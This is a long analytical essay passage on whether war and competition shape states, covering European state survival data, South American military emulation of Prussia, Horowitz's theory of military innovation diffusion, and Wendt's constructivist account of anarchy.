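Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of long-run history, commented under Greer's essay that the three cases were special instances of a much broader theory. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues had built a model to predict where and when the largest societies arose. Turchin's theory relies on multilevel selection, which acts both among groups and among the members of each group. Constant war would favour institutions that hold very large groups together, even though their members have reasons to undermine them. For example, each taxpayer would gain by evading regular taxation, but it can still spread if societies that collect taxes defeat societies that don't.

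Because warfare was harsher in some places than in others, much of this research focuses on the Eurasian steppe, where nomads fought on horseback. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) compare several explanations in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* and find that both factors in the title help predict where large societies developed. A later paper, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, adds nomadic confederations to a model of farming states and follows states larger than 200,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of the United Kingdom, over three thousand years. Modellers can disable one mechanism at a time to see which parts of the historical pattern depend on it.

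These studies are a better test than Greer's comparison in one respect, because they also cover places where large states did not form. But a model can correctly predict where large states formed without showing whether they grew by conquering weaker neighbours or by copying the nomads' cavalry and uniting for protection. Greer accepted Turchin's results but thought Turchin treated social complexity as a single scale, whereas he wanted to know why war produced different institutions in different regions.

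### Small states that outlived larger ones

The political scientist Scott Abramson tested the European story against a map of every European state from 1100 to 1790. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), he counts a political unit as a state if no foreign power occupies it, it can tax, and it has its own executive. Worms therefore counts as a state from 1184 and Lübeck from 1226, when they gained the right to collect taxes and tolls. Territories under one ruler count as one state even if they keep separate parliaments.

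The median European state covered about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 but only about 290 in 1790, which is less than the area of Malta. Average size seems to support Tilly's account, since it rose from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to about 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states dominate that average.

Abramson also compared how long states lasted. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the seventy-fifth percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the twenty-fifth. This pattern did not change significantly during the "military revolution", the centuries when siege guns, new fortifications and larger armies are supposed to have made small states unviable. However, for most of the period both states in this comparison would have been smaller than average, because very large states such as France raised the average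 so much.

Abramson's explanation is that money could buy soldiers. In the fifteenth century Venice's revenue was 60 percent greater than France's, and a rich city could hire a commander and his men for a season. Towns could also combine their forces, as the Swabian League did in 1385 when it raised more than 12,000 infantry. But the league coordinated poorly because some forty commissioners had to agree to each manoeuvre, and in 1388 it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller army of lords.

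If wealth protected small states, more of them should have formed where towns grew. Abramson divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and found this pattern, but independence might also have helped towns to grow. To isolate the effect of towns on the number of states, he used slow changes in temperature that made some places better for growing wheat. Good harvests could feed more townspeople but had no obvious direct effect on the number of states. He estimated that doubling a square's urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 states. Large territorial states formed mostly outside the urban belt that ran from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy.

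This is strong evidence that war did not steadily eliminate small states before 1790. It is weaker evidence against selection itself, because Lewontin's conditions do not require the winning trait to be size. If cities that could borrow and hire troops outlasted lordships that could not, competition was selecting for access to credit. That would still be a problem for realists who expect competition to favour expansion, since a rich city could last for centuries without conquering much.

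### The same maps with the wars added

Abramson compared states' sizes and lifespans but did not check which of them had been at war. In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) matched his borders, recorded every five years, with Peter Brecke's list of violent conflicts, and focused on 1490 to 1790. The combined data include 346 wars between states. They counted a transfer of land as a war gain only if the two states had fought on opposite sides during the transfer or immediately before it. They counted land that a ruler gave up under threat as a peaceful gain, so the method probably understates the role of force.

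They measured concentration as the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belong to the same state. It rose from 9 percent in 1490 to 23 percent in 1790, equivalent to going from about eleven equal-sized states to about four. Yet the number of states fell only from 263 to 215 over the same period, so on these data most of the decline that Tilly described came after the French Revolution.

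An invented example shows how Abramson and Cederman can both be right. Europe begins with eight large states of 100 units each and a hundred small ones of one unit each. The large states fight until four remain, each with 200 units. All the small states survive, but seventy of them split in two when their rulers divide the land between two sons. The number of states has risen from 108 to 174, the median state has shrunk by half, and small states have survived better than large ones. Yet concentration has doubled, from about 10 to 20 percent, entirely through conquest. Neorealism is mainly about great powers, so concentration is a better test of it than median size, but a theory about the survival of states in general has to explain why the hundred small ones survived.

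Cederman and his co-authors also traced how individual powers grew. Prussia expanded mostly by war from the middle of the seventeenth century, when it took part of Pomerania, and it later seized Silesia. Russia made most of its gains from other states by war after the mid-sixteenth century. France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war after 1490. The Habsburgs owed much of their early growth to marriages. They could not marry into the Ottoman dynasty, however, and took their southeastern lands by force after the siege of Vienna in 1683. These four were among the winners, so their histories cannot show whether fighting benefited states in general.

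Cederman and colleagues examined every pair of states in every five-year period, for a total of more than three million observations. Larger states gained land from smaller ones slowly in peacetime, and war made the gains much larger. States that had already conquered a lot tended to conquer more, and states that had lost land in earlier wars tended to lose more. Distance and rough terrain slowed conquest.

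Large states had a higher death rate overall in these data, as Abramson had found, and war by itself was only weakly related to state death. Cederman and his co-authors accept that this contradicts a simple "Darwinian" account. But they also found that small states were far more likely than large ones to die in wartime, and less likely to die in peacetime. Many states disappeared for reasons unrelated to war, such as dynastic unions, and counting those deaths together with conquests hides the danger that war posed to small states.

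Their evidence on who started the wars is most relevant to power-seeking. Large states, especially those that had conquered before, were more likely to start wars, and the resulting transfers of territory strongly favoured the side that started them. This partly links ambition to strength, since states in early modern Europe that were willing to attack gained land by it, and the land made them stronger. But governments choose their wars, so the result does not mean that a state would have gained by attacking more often than it did.

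The evidence is less clear about why earlier conquerors kept conquering. Each conquest may have made the next one easier. Sweden, for example, supplied its armies from occupied Germany during the Thirty Years' War and hardly had to raise taxes at home. Or some states may have won both early and late wars because they had a lasting advantage, such as a better army or a safer location. When the statisticians compared each country only with itself at other times, which removes such lasting differences, the effect of past conquests became too small to distinguish from zero. When they compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, most of the effect remained. If conquest made further conquest easier, a state could have become large and stayed large through early luck, so the realist argument requires that conquerors had a lasting advantage and that it came from their policies.

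### Marriages, wills and the Church

Rulers could also acquire kingdoms without war. Gorski and Sharma (2017), in *Beyond the Tilly thesis*, call the Darwinian account anachronistic because it depicts predatory rulers of sovereign states fighting total wars. In their view, the rulers of Latin Christendom were heads of families who mostly fought limited wars and cared more about their lineage than their borders. States became fewer partly because more families left everything to the eldest son. Cederman's group reports Gorski and Sharma's finding that the number of dynasties fell from twelve to five between 1300 and 1610.

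The county of Nassau shows how the older custom of dividing land among heirs broke up states. Abramson's maps show it as one state in 1160. Two brothers divided it in 1255, and after one of them died, his half became three states in 1303. If the county had passed to the eldest son each time, it would have stayed whole, and its rulers could have inherited neighbouring land when other ruling families died out. Inheritance by the eldest son could therefore have spread by selection without any battles. However, which family died out first was largely chance, and a ruler could also have adopted the rule because he had seen what division did to others. Dynastic marriages were also sometimes connected to war, since many were written into peace treaties.

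Other scholars trace the origins of the state to an earlier period and to causes other than war. *New Perspectives on State Formation*, a review of recent books, emphasizes the medieval Church. This affects Tilly's first argument more than his second. If a king's clerks learned record-keeping from bishops, war did not cause him to keep records, but the records may still have helped him defeat a neighbour who kept none. Biologists likewise distinguish how a mutation arises from why it spreads.

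### European armies outside Europe

If centuries of war had made European states generally better at fighting, the advantage should have shown when they met states from other continents. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* (2017) that it mostly did not before the Industrial Revolution. European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the large drilled armies that competition in Europe had supposedly produced. Europeans succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states they could not have beaten.

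Sharman extended the argument in his book *Empires of the Weak*. As the historian Sarah Kinkel (2019) explains in her review, many colonies began as the private ventures of trading companies. In Asia and Africa, European traders largely depended on the goodwill of rulers such as the Mughal emperors. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire with several hundred Spaniards, but he had thousands of allied troops, and imported diseases killed much of the population. European states sent large professional armies against one non-European enemy, the Ottoman Empire, and between 1450 and 1750 they lost more often than they won.

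A defender of selection can answer that fitness depends on surroundings. Competition in Europe rewarded states that could besiege a fortress fifty miles away, and nobody could ship such an army to India at a reasonable cost. The Habsburg conquests after 1683 also suggest that European armies had become better at fighting the Ottomans by the end of the period. These are fair points, but if fitness depends on surroundings, a European ruler's success against his neighbours is poor evidence that his institutions were efficient in general, or that they would win against a different kind of opponent.

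### Where the selection argument fits best

The periods that fit the argument best had frequent wars, victors who could keep what they took, and a century or more for the results to accumulate. Unification took 136 years in Sengoku Japan and 250 in Warring States China, but Europe was still divided after three and a half centuries. This may be partly because alliances and mountains protected more of the losers in Europe. One of Greer's readers suggested that Chinese elites also wanted unity, but Greer doubted this because the states that Qin attacked resisted as fiercely as any country facing a foreign invader.

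The ability to absorb the defeated probably mattered most. A king who ruled through local nobles could take a province by replacing or winning over a few hundred people, and the peasants would pay the new lord as they had the old. After the French Revolution, a conqueror increasingly faced a population that thought of itself as a nation. Territorial concentration in Europe nevertheless stayed above 30 percent throughout the nineteenth century, while a few empires and newly unified nations held most of the land. It fell after the First World War and, except during Hitler's brief conquests, kept falling, reaching 17 percent after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, a level last seen in the early seventeenth century. Cederman's group thinks that Tilly's theory cannot explain this reversal, but that nationalism and norms against conquest may.

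Frequent war has not produced the same result everywhere. Cederman and his co-authors cite work by Mark Dincecco and others that links warfare in Africa to high government revenue but also to a great deal of internal conflict. Strong states have also formed without much war. Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang argue that the early states of Korea and Japan, between 400 and 800 CE, arose from emulation and learning rather than military competition.

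Both winners and losers usually survive modern wars. Schenoni argues in *Bringing War Back In* that war therefore has contradictory effects on states today. He adds that defeated states can be rebuilt only when they face a new external threat. A state weakened by defeat can thus survive for decades while remaining weak, whereas in Sengoku Japan a stronger neighbour would probably have taken its land.

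## Military copying as inheritance of acquired traits

A defeated state that survives can study the army that beat it, as Prussia and France both did in the nineteenth century. After Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, Prussian reformers borrowed heavily from the French. In 1870 and 1871 Prussia and its German allies beat France, and French governments then rebuilt their army on Prussian lines.

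Fifty years before Darwin published his theory, the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that animals change much like this. He thought an animal acquires traits by using its body and its offspring inherit them. For example, a blacksmith's arm grows thick from hammering, and his children are born with thick arms. Biologists have abandoned the idea for most bodily traits because exercise does not rewrite the genes that parents pass on. States don't have this barrier, since a government that introduces conscription leaves its successors a law and a corps of trained officers, and foreign governments can send people to learn from that corps.

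Such a change counts as inheritance only if it outlasts the people who made it. A good drill is lost if the regiment drops it when the colonel who taught it retires. But if the drill goes into the manual and the academy teaches it to cadets, later officers inherit it. An army can accumulate improvements this way for a century without any state dying, which would answer the objection that states die too rarely to adapt. Inheritance of this kind would not rule out selection, since Darwin himself believed that animals inherit some acquired traits.

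### From a rival's victory to a lasting habit

To copy a rival, a government has to notice that the rival is doing something better, work out what it is, adapt it to its own country and make it last, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Prussia clearly won the war of 1870, but there are many possible explanations for its victory. It had a large trained reserve, a general staff that had planned the railway timetables, and better artillery, and it faced some poor French generals. The French infantry had the better rifle, so a government that copied everything about the winner would have copied an inferior weapon. Governments also watch their rivals more closely at some times than at others. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, observes that armed forces take most interest in how innovation works when they feel unready for an approaching threat or unable to cope with a present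 one.

The Washington think tank Defense Priorities gives the standard argument for copying a foreign model, that innovation is hard and risky while proven practices are cheaper to adopt. But what counts as proven changes over time. Much of the world admired the French army until 1870, so a government that copied it in 1869 would have chosen a proven model just before it failed. Victories can also support more than one model. Small professional armies won wars in the nineteenth century too, so battlefield results don't fully explain why France, Prussia and finally Britain moved towards armies of citizens.

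A state may choose a suitable foreign military model and still fail to adopt it. Indonesia employed thousands of American-trained officers during the Cold War, but its armed forces did not come to resemble the American ones. Japan adopted Western military ideas within a few decades of 1868. Both countries had access to foreign teaching, but the outcome depended partly on whether a domestic organization could interpret and apply the ideas.

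Armies often fail at the last step, making the change permanent. Griffin reviews several studies of soldiers who adapted well in battle while their institutions learned little. Nina Kollars studied the gun trucks that American soldiers improvised by armouring and arming supply lorries. The soldiers' informal networks solved the immediate problem but did not necessarily lead to permanent change. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, found that good adaptation by small units may even reduce the pressure on the army to learn, because the units are coping. In terms of the selection argument, an adaptation that the army does not adopt is a trait that helps the soldiers who acquire it but is lost when they go home.

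### Chile, Argentina and Brazil

The South American republics are a good place to look for competitive copying, because they had fought large wars with one another and their armies did little planning or training. Chile was the first to copy, and *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* (Resende-Santos, 2007) describes how it copied the Prussian army wholesale, including its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff. The other republics then had to compare their own armies with Chile's.

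| Country | Foreign training mission | Conscription law |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | German, from 1885 | 1900 |
| Argentina | German, from 1899 | 1901 |
| Brazil | French, from 1919 | 1908, in force from 1916 |

In a review excerpted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the historian Andrew Kirkendall credits Resende-Santos's book, the source of this account, with showing how far the three countries acted out of fear of one another. Chile began copying before it had finished its war against Bolivia and Peru (1879–1884), because it expected war with Argentina as well. The winners had seen in war how badly their armies worked, and the land they had taken made their neighbours more hostile. This new threat led them to copy, even though they had won with their old armies.

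Argentina waited about a decade, and Resende-Santos (2007) argues in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* that lack of money was not the reason. Argentina was among the richest countries in the world, and its economy grew by an estimated 5 percent a year between 1870 and 1914. By 1896 its war minister was warning that a country could no longer improvise an army. Many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its close ties to Chile, but their government hired German instructors anyway. That choice supports the competitive explanation, because a government that copied out of friendship or cultural sympathy would have hired instructors from another country. By the outbreak of the First World War, Argentina was the strongest military power on the continent.

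Brazil was slowest, although its first two presidents after 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was. As Kirkendall explains, civilians distrusted the military, and the national government was too weak to impose conscription on the states. So a state could be afraid and know the remedy, yet still be slow to adopt it. Brazil sent officers to train in Germany before 1914. Germany's defeat then discredited the German model in Brazil, although the Brazilian army had fought in none of the battles, and Brazil turned to France.

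The armies of the ten South American republics became more alike during these decades, even though none of the republics disappeared. The practices also passed through several countries in succession. Prussia learned from Napoleonic France, Chile learned the Prussian system, and Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela hired Chilean advisers to teach it to them. A line of descent four states long is hard to find among colonies. But France had meanwhile copied Prussia, so it is no longer clear which of the two is the parent.

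Scholars disagree about how well the copies worked. Resende-Santos calls Chile's emulation successful. *The grand illusion*, a study by William Sater and Holger Herwig, argues that the army looked Prussian but was ill-fed, poorly equipped and corrupt, and that some of the German trainers profited from weapons sales and land deals. A war would have tested the copies, but South America had no major war between states from 1884 to 1929. Chile and Argentina came close several times, and their rivalry was intense enough to make both countries copy, but it never showed which copies worked.

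Governments also had a domestic reason to want better armies. Rebellions had troubled most of the region for decades, and they became much rarer where the army grew strong, although military coups did not. Kirkendall adds that the reforms, which civilian governments had introduced, weakened civilian control over the army in the long run. A government that copied to protect itself from Chile could thus unintentionally make itself vulnerable to its own officers.

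Other cases also show that threats alone don't explain copying. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, observes that states do not always emulate the leading powers promptly or uniformly, although neorealism suggests they should. He argues that vulnerability gives a government a reason to copy or innovate, but that the result also depends on its ability to extract resources from society. Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, applies this approach to Russia, where reforms attempted in 1992, 1997 and 2003 failed to transform the armed forces and one begun in 2008 succeeded. That reform succeeded in the sense that it changed the army, which nonetheless failed to take Kyiv in 2022.

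### What it takes to adopt an innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes a more general explanation of who copies, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. He argues that a state needs the money to buy or build a new technology and an organization able to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. Financial intensity is how much money an innovation requires, and it is high when each unit is expensive and the technology has few civilian uses that would lower its price. Organizational capital is an organization's capacity to change, and some innovations demand more of it than others. Horowitz judges it partly by an organization's age, reasoning that old organizations have settled routines and people with an interest in keeping them.

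His main cases combine these requirements differently:

| Innovation | Money required | Organizational change required | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | A few navies |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Lower | Nine states |
| Suicide attacks | Low | High | Some militant groups, several older ones late or never |

A navy that buys a carrier must also train pilots and deck crews, and its admirals must accept that aircraft can decide a battle in which the ships never see each other. Britain built the first carriers with a full-length flight deck, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had gone further in using them. Nuclear weapons were expensive, but an air force could at first carry them in the kind of bomber it already flew. Horowitz expects rich states to keep their lead when money is the main obstacle to adopting an innovation, and newer competitors to overtake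 established ones when the main obstacle is organizational. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his book quotes him as saying that these financial and organizational requirements affect how fast and how far an innovation spreads and how it changes international politics.

States can also respond to a military innovation without copying it. Al Jundi's magazine summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power* lists offsetting or countering the innovation, forming alliances and moving towards neutrality. The Soviet Union answered American carriers largely with submarines and missiles. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but relied on an American guarantee. Counting only carriers and warheads would miss these responses.

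Suicide terrorism is a tactic of groups rather than states, but it provides a large number of cases, which great powers do not. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, compared all terrorist groups, including those that never adopted the tactic, and found that the organizational change required and the links between groups both affected its spread. The tactic costs little, but a group built around experienced fighters has to reorganize if its attackers die on their first mission. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) points out that the most successful groups of the previous era had particular trouble with this. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted the tactic. Fatah, the main faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization, did so almost twenty years after it appeared.

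Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, re-examined this case and concluded that it does not support the theory after correcting problems in Horowitz's research design. They think groups adopt suicide attacks partly because they need a way to overcome enemies with superior technology. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on diplomatic history and security studies, they also objected to using a group's age to measure its flexibility and proposed using its size instead. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* offers another explanation, in which a collectivist culture makes a group more likely to adopt the tactic.

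The argument about age and size matters for states too. If researchers cannot agree on how to recognize organizational capital before they see who adopts, they can always say afterwards that the adopters had it. Fitness raised the same problem. The ETA and IRA cases are also ambiguous. Both groups may have been able to adopt suicide attacks but not wanted to, since the attacks might have repelled their supporters at home.

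### Armed drones

The requirements for adopting armed drones changed within about fifteen years. Early armed drones, such as the American Predator, were large aircraft that needed airfields, satellite links and analysts to interpret their video. Gilli and Gilli argued in 2016 that these demands would slow their spread, and that even rich countries with capable armed forces had struggled to build or adopt them. Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2022 that autocracies became more likely to acquire armed drones after China entered the export market around 2011. In that case, the traits that spread depended on what a supplier would sell as well as on what worked.

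The war in Ukraine then made small drones a main weapon of both armies. Many are built from commercial parts for a few hundred dollars, so almost any army can afford them. Using them well still takes organization, because units need trained pilots and technicians who can respond when the enemy jams a frequency. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia set up its own in 2025.

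Stronger states have also copied weaker ones. Russia began launching Iranian Shahed attack drones at Ukraine in 2022 and soon manufactured its own version. In December 2025 the United States announced that it had stationed a squadron of cheap attack drones, modelled on the same Iranian design, in the Middle East. Both countries copied a much weaker state's weapon that had worked or looked useful. This is a problem for any version of the selection argument in which the practices of the strongest states spread because those states are strong, since a useful weapon can spread widely while the state that designed it gains little.

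### Copying what looks modern

Some sociologists think that governments copy mainly what states are supposed to have. John Meyer and his colleagues developed this view in the 1990s. They imagined explorers discovering an unknown island society, and predicted that it would soon acquire a constitution, the usual ministries, a school system and official statistics, whether or not these suited its circumstances. International organizations and professional experts would supply the model. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman applied the idea to weapons, arguing that advanced weapons, like a flag or a national airline, can be signs that a country is modern and sovereign, so governments may buy them even if cheaper weapons would serve them better.

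There is some evidence that armed forces adopt practices for reasons other than fighting effectiveness. Griffin cites a study of Norwegian military doctrine by Kjell Inge Bjerga and Torunn Haaland, which found that innovation in a small state can serve an important purpose even if it does little to improve fighting effectiveness. King's College London's *A realistic defence for emerging countries* warns governments against ocean-going navies and prestige air forces that suit a national story better than a likely threat, and recommends making an attack slow and costly for the attacker instead. Governments would not need this advice if competition reliably punished those that built such prestige forces.

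Competition and legitimacy are hard to separate as explanations for military copying because governments tend to admire armies that win. After 1871 the Prussian army was both the most effective model available and the most prestigious, so Chile's choice fits either explanation. Brazil's turn from Germany to France also fits both, because defeat made German methods look less effective and less respectable. Cases in which a model is useful but not prestigious, or prestigious but not useful, are more informative. Competition better explains why a government would copy an effective weapon from a country it despises, as the United States did with an Iranian drone. If a government with no serious enemy buys a few supersonic fighters and lacks the spare parts to fly them, legitimacy is the better explanation.

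The two explanations also differ on which states should copy first. If competition drives copying, the most threatened states should copy first, and what they copy should suit their particular enemy. If states copy for legitimacy, those with the most ties to international organizations and foreign experts should copy first, and threatened and safe states should end up with similar equipment. The order in South America fits the competition explanation better, at least for Chile and Argentina.

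Researchers could also look at the parts of an army that foreigners don't see, such as ammunition stocks, rations and hours of training. Their state in Chile seems to suggest that the government copied for legitimacy, but officials might also have stolen the money from a government that wanted an effective army. A better test would be to follow the same government as a threat grows. If it is copying for safety, it should spend more on ammunition and training, but if it is copying for appearance, it has no reason to.

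Looking modern can also protect a state, as adopting European legal codes may have protected Japan and Siam. Where powerful states spare countries that look modern, competition and the pursuit of legitimacy both push governments to look modern.

### Whether copying rescues the selection argument

The South American record gives some support to Rendall, who counts a state's imitators as its offspring. South American states adopted Prussian practices because Prussia had won, so success in competition determined which practices spread. This was selection if the population consists of military practices.

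Military copying was selection based on very few trials. If the French army had won at Sedan, for whatever reason, Chile might well have hired French instructors, and Colombia would later have learned French methods from Chile. Copying spread the result of one war to countries that had no part in it. Ten armies with the same kind of general staff may therefore provide only one piece of evidence that general staffs are useful.

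Copying also reduces the differences among states that selection depends on. In the earlier example with the Price equation, four states spent between 2 and 8 percent of output on arms, and selection raised the average by 0.15 points in one period. Suppose the three lower spenders now close half the gap to the highest spender in every period. The variance then falls to a quarter of its previous value each period, and so does selection's contribution if spending remains equally useful. Selection therefore adds only about 0.05 points over all later periods combined. Average spending climbs from 5 percent towards 8, and selection accounts for about 0.2 of those 3 points.

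For a practice that a state either has or lacks, such as conscription, the variance among states is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of states that have it. The variance is highest when half of them do. Innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, according to the *Book Review* of Horowitz's work in the Yale Review of International Studies. States differ most in the steep middle of that curve, so copying is fastest when selection would have the most variation to act on. Copying also shortens the period in which states without the practice could suffer for lacking it.

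A defender can answer that states still differ in how well they copy, and that competition selects for this ability instead, so states that learn quickly outlast those that learn slowly. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and Japan's rise after 1868 fits it. Brazil does not fit it well, since it was the slowest of the three to reform yet kept its independence and its place among the continent's largest states. Neither does the Sikh kingdom of Punjab. Its ruler Ranjit Singh hired veterans of Napoleon's armies in the 1820s to train a modern infantry, but Britain annexed the kingdom in 1849 after two hard wars. Location and the size of the enemy mattered more there than skill at copying. Supporting the hypothesis would require comparing fast and slow learners that faced similar threats, but the studies of South America and Russia compare how far states reformed rather than what became of them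 afterwards.

Copying is more an alternative to the selection argument than a defence of it. It explains the convergence of armies better than the removal of weak states does, and it works through decisions that governments could have made differently. Selection remains only in the penalty for refusing to copy. That penalty was severe around Punjab, where states that failed to match a conqueror's army were in great danger and even those that tried could lose. It has been mild elsewhere. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, has relied on police and treaties since, and is still independent.

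Chile, Argentina and Brazil copied weapons, conscription laws and staff colleges from countries with imperial aims, mainly because they were afraid of one another. Like the fourth tribe in Schmookler's parable, they could copy an army without adopting those aims.

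## Whether states can change what competition rewards

Chile and Argentina armed because each expected the other to attack. Neorealists trace such expectations to anarchy, the absence of a government above states. Without one to protect it, each state has to look after itself, a condition they call self-help. If self-help follows from anarchy, competition will favour states that attend to their own strength for as long as there is no world government.

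The political scientist Alexander Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, accepts that states today mostly rely on self-help but denies that anarchy alone made them do so. He thinks they learned it from how they treated one another. They might therefore unlearn it, and competition could then favour different policies.

### How states come to distrust one another

Canada and Cuba are both near the United States and much weaker, but American military power means something very different to each. Similarly, Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, observes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones, a difference that a theory counting only weapons cannot explain.

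To show where such attitudes come from, Wendt imagines two states meeting for the first time. Both want to survive, and neither wants to conquer. One makes a gesture, such as laying down its weapons or brandishing them. The other guesses what the gesture means and responds, and the first state then interprets that response. After enough exchanges, each has settled expectations about the other and about what its own safety requires. Wendt compares this to contact with aliens. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as a threat. If one ship arrived and its crew seemed to say that they came in peace, we would stay alert but probably try to reassure them in return. Anarchy is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why we would respond differently.

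States that come to distrust each other may find it hard to stop. A government that disarms may suffer for it, and leaders don't want to break the commitments they have made to voters and allies. Wendt concedes that a realist could accept all this and still think that self-help, once learned, is almost impossible to change.

### One predator among a hundred pacifists

Wendt left aggressive states out of this first encounter, and his argument becomes harder to sustain when he brings them in. Human nature, domestic politics or past mistreatment may dispose a state to conquest. Its neighbours must then compete for power too, or risk destruction. "One predator will best a hundred pacifists," Wendt writes, because anarchy offers no guarantees. He finds this predator argument powerful because, like Schmookler's parable, it requires only one state to seek power.

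Wendt thinks the damage a predatory state does depends on how the other states regard one another when it appears. If they already treat an attack on one as an attack on all, they will help the victim even when they are not in danger themselves. If they distrust one another, they will be slow to combine and likely to quarrel once the danger has passed. In his 1995 article, he gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an example of a collective response and says that aggressors prosper where the states that want peace are divided or naive.

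Wendt also denies that a predatory state's success leads to more predatory states. He says it mainly "teaches other states to respond in kind." This fits the South American record, in which frightened states acquired armies but not imperial aims. But governments have to learn this lesson only because ignoring it could destroy their states. Selection therefore remains in Wendt's account as a threat, which can shape policy even if few states die.

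Wendt hopes that reassurance, or even appeasement, might change a state that past mistreatment made aggressive, and he suggests that Nazi Germany may have been such a state. That example gives little reason for hope, because Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland in 1938 and German troops occupied Prague within six months. Better treatment in the 1920s might have kept Hitler out of power, but a government that already faces an aggressive state has to decide whether concessions will calm it or strengthen it.

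### What a government can know about its neighbours

Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, criticizes Wendt for failing to consider how uncertainty influences states. Wendt had answered this point briefly five years earlier. He agreed that no state can be certain of another's intentions, but added that he could not be certain of walking safely to class either. "Possibility is not probability," he wrote, and war between most pairs of states is very unlikely.

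That is true, but even a small chance of conquest can justify keeping an army when the possible loss is very large. If conquest would be a hundred times as damaging as the expense of an army, the army is worth having whenever it lowers the chance of conquest by more than one percentage point. Wendt also has police to protect him on his way to class, while states have no comparable protection.

Friendly gestures can reduce a government's uncertainty if a predator would be less likely to make them than a peaceful state. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its neighbour is a predator. A peaceful neighbour would make a conciliatory gesture nine times in ten, and a predator trying to lull its victim would do so six times in ten. After five such gestures, if each is independent evidence, the estimate falls to about 1.4 percent. But if predators make the gesture as often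 as peaceful states do, the estimate stays at 10 percent however often the neighbour repeats it. The useful gestures are therefore those that would require a predator to give up something it needs. Wendt cites Soviet efforts at reassurance in the late 1980s. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which a leader planning an invasion would have been unlikely to do.

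Even a convincing gesture reveals little about how later governments will behave. If a peaceful neighbour has a 1 percent chance each year of turning aggressive, it has about a 26 percent chance of doing so within thirty years. Armies take years to build, so a government may arm against a neighbour's future leaders even if it fully trusts the present ones. This is the best version of the objection about uncertainty, because two friendly governments can do nothing today that would completely remove the problem.

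### Natural and cultural selection

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt distinguishes two ways a trait can spread among states. Under natural selection, poorly adapted states disappear and better-adapted ones replace them. Cultural selection covers imitation and learning, including what states learn from how others treat them.

Wendt thinks natural selection may explain how self-help began. Before institutions existed to restrain them, states that happened to be aggressive and selfish would have prospered at the expense of the rest. He cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. Spread over three thousand years, however, the net loss is about 23 percent per century, and most of the early units were presumably villages or small bands. Wendt suspects that even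 then imitation mattered more than natural selection, because imitation can change a whole population within a generation.

Wendt considers natural selection marginal for modern states because it works only where survival is difficult. In his view, the death rate of European states dropped dramatically after the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and even Germany and Japan came back after their defeat in 1945. He prefers to explain this by sovereignty, in which states recognize one another's right to exist and limit their aggression accordingly. Another possible reason is that states are large organizations built for self-defence, which makes them harder to kill than people, but that doesn't explain why weak states survive among strong ones or why modern states last longer than earlier ones did.

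The year 1648 is much too early, since states kept dying in large numbers until 1945. Wendt can account for some of these deaths, since he argues in his 1992 article that European states conquered African and Native American peoples partly because they did not recognize those peoples as sovereign. But Austria, Prussia and Russia had dealt with Poland as a fellow state for centuries before they partitioned it.

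A low death rate also doesn't prove that selection pressure is weak. Few people die by walking off cliffs, because nearly everyone stops at the edge. If states survive because they all arm, very few will die, although any state that stopped arming might. States without armies provide better evidence. Besides Costa Rica, several small Pacific countries have survived without an army since they became independent, so the pressure to arm is weak at least for states in such places.

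### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt argues that anarchy can take at least three forms, which he calls cultures and names after Hobbes, Locke and Kant. States regard one another differently in each culture, so different policies serve them well.

| Culture | How states see one another | Policies that tend to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | As enemies, who would destroy or enslave them | Arming heavily, assuming the worst, attacking first if war seems near |
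| Lockean | As rivals, who may fight over territory but accept each other's right to exist | Pursuing limited aims, relying partly on recognition for safety |
| Kantian | As friends, who settle disputes without violence and resist attackers together | Keeping commitments, helping other members under attack |

A trait that helps a state in one international culture can harm it in another. A state surrounded by enemies has to act like a conqueror even if it only wants to be safe, since restraint would put it at a disadvantage. Weak states die in such a system, empires grow, and neutrality is difficult. Among rivals, a government can worry less about its immediate survival and spend its money on other things. Among friends, building a large army without the others' agreement might only alarm them.

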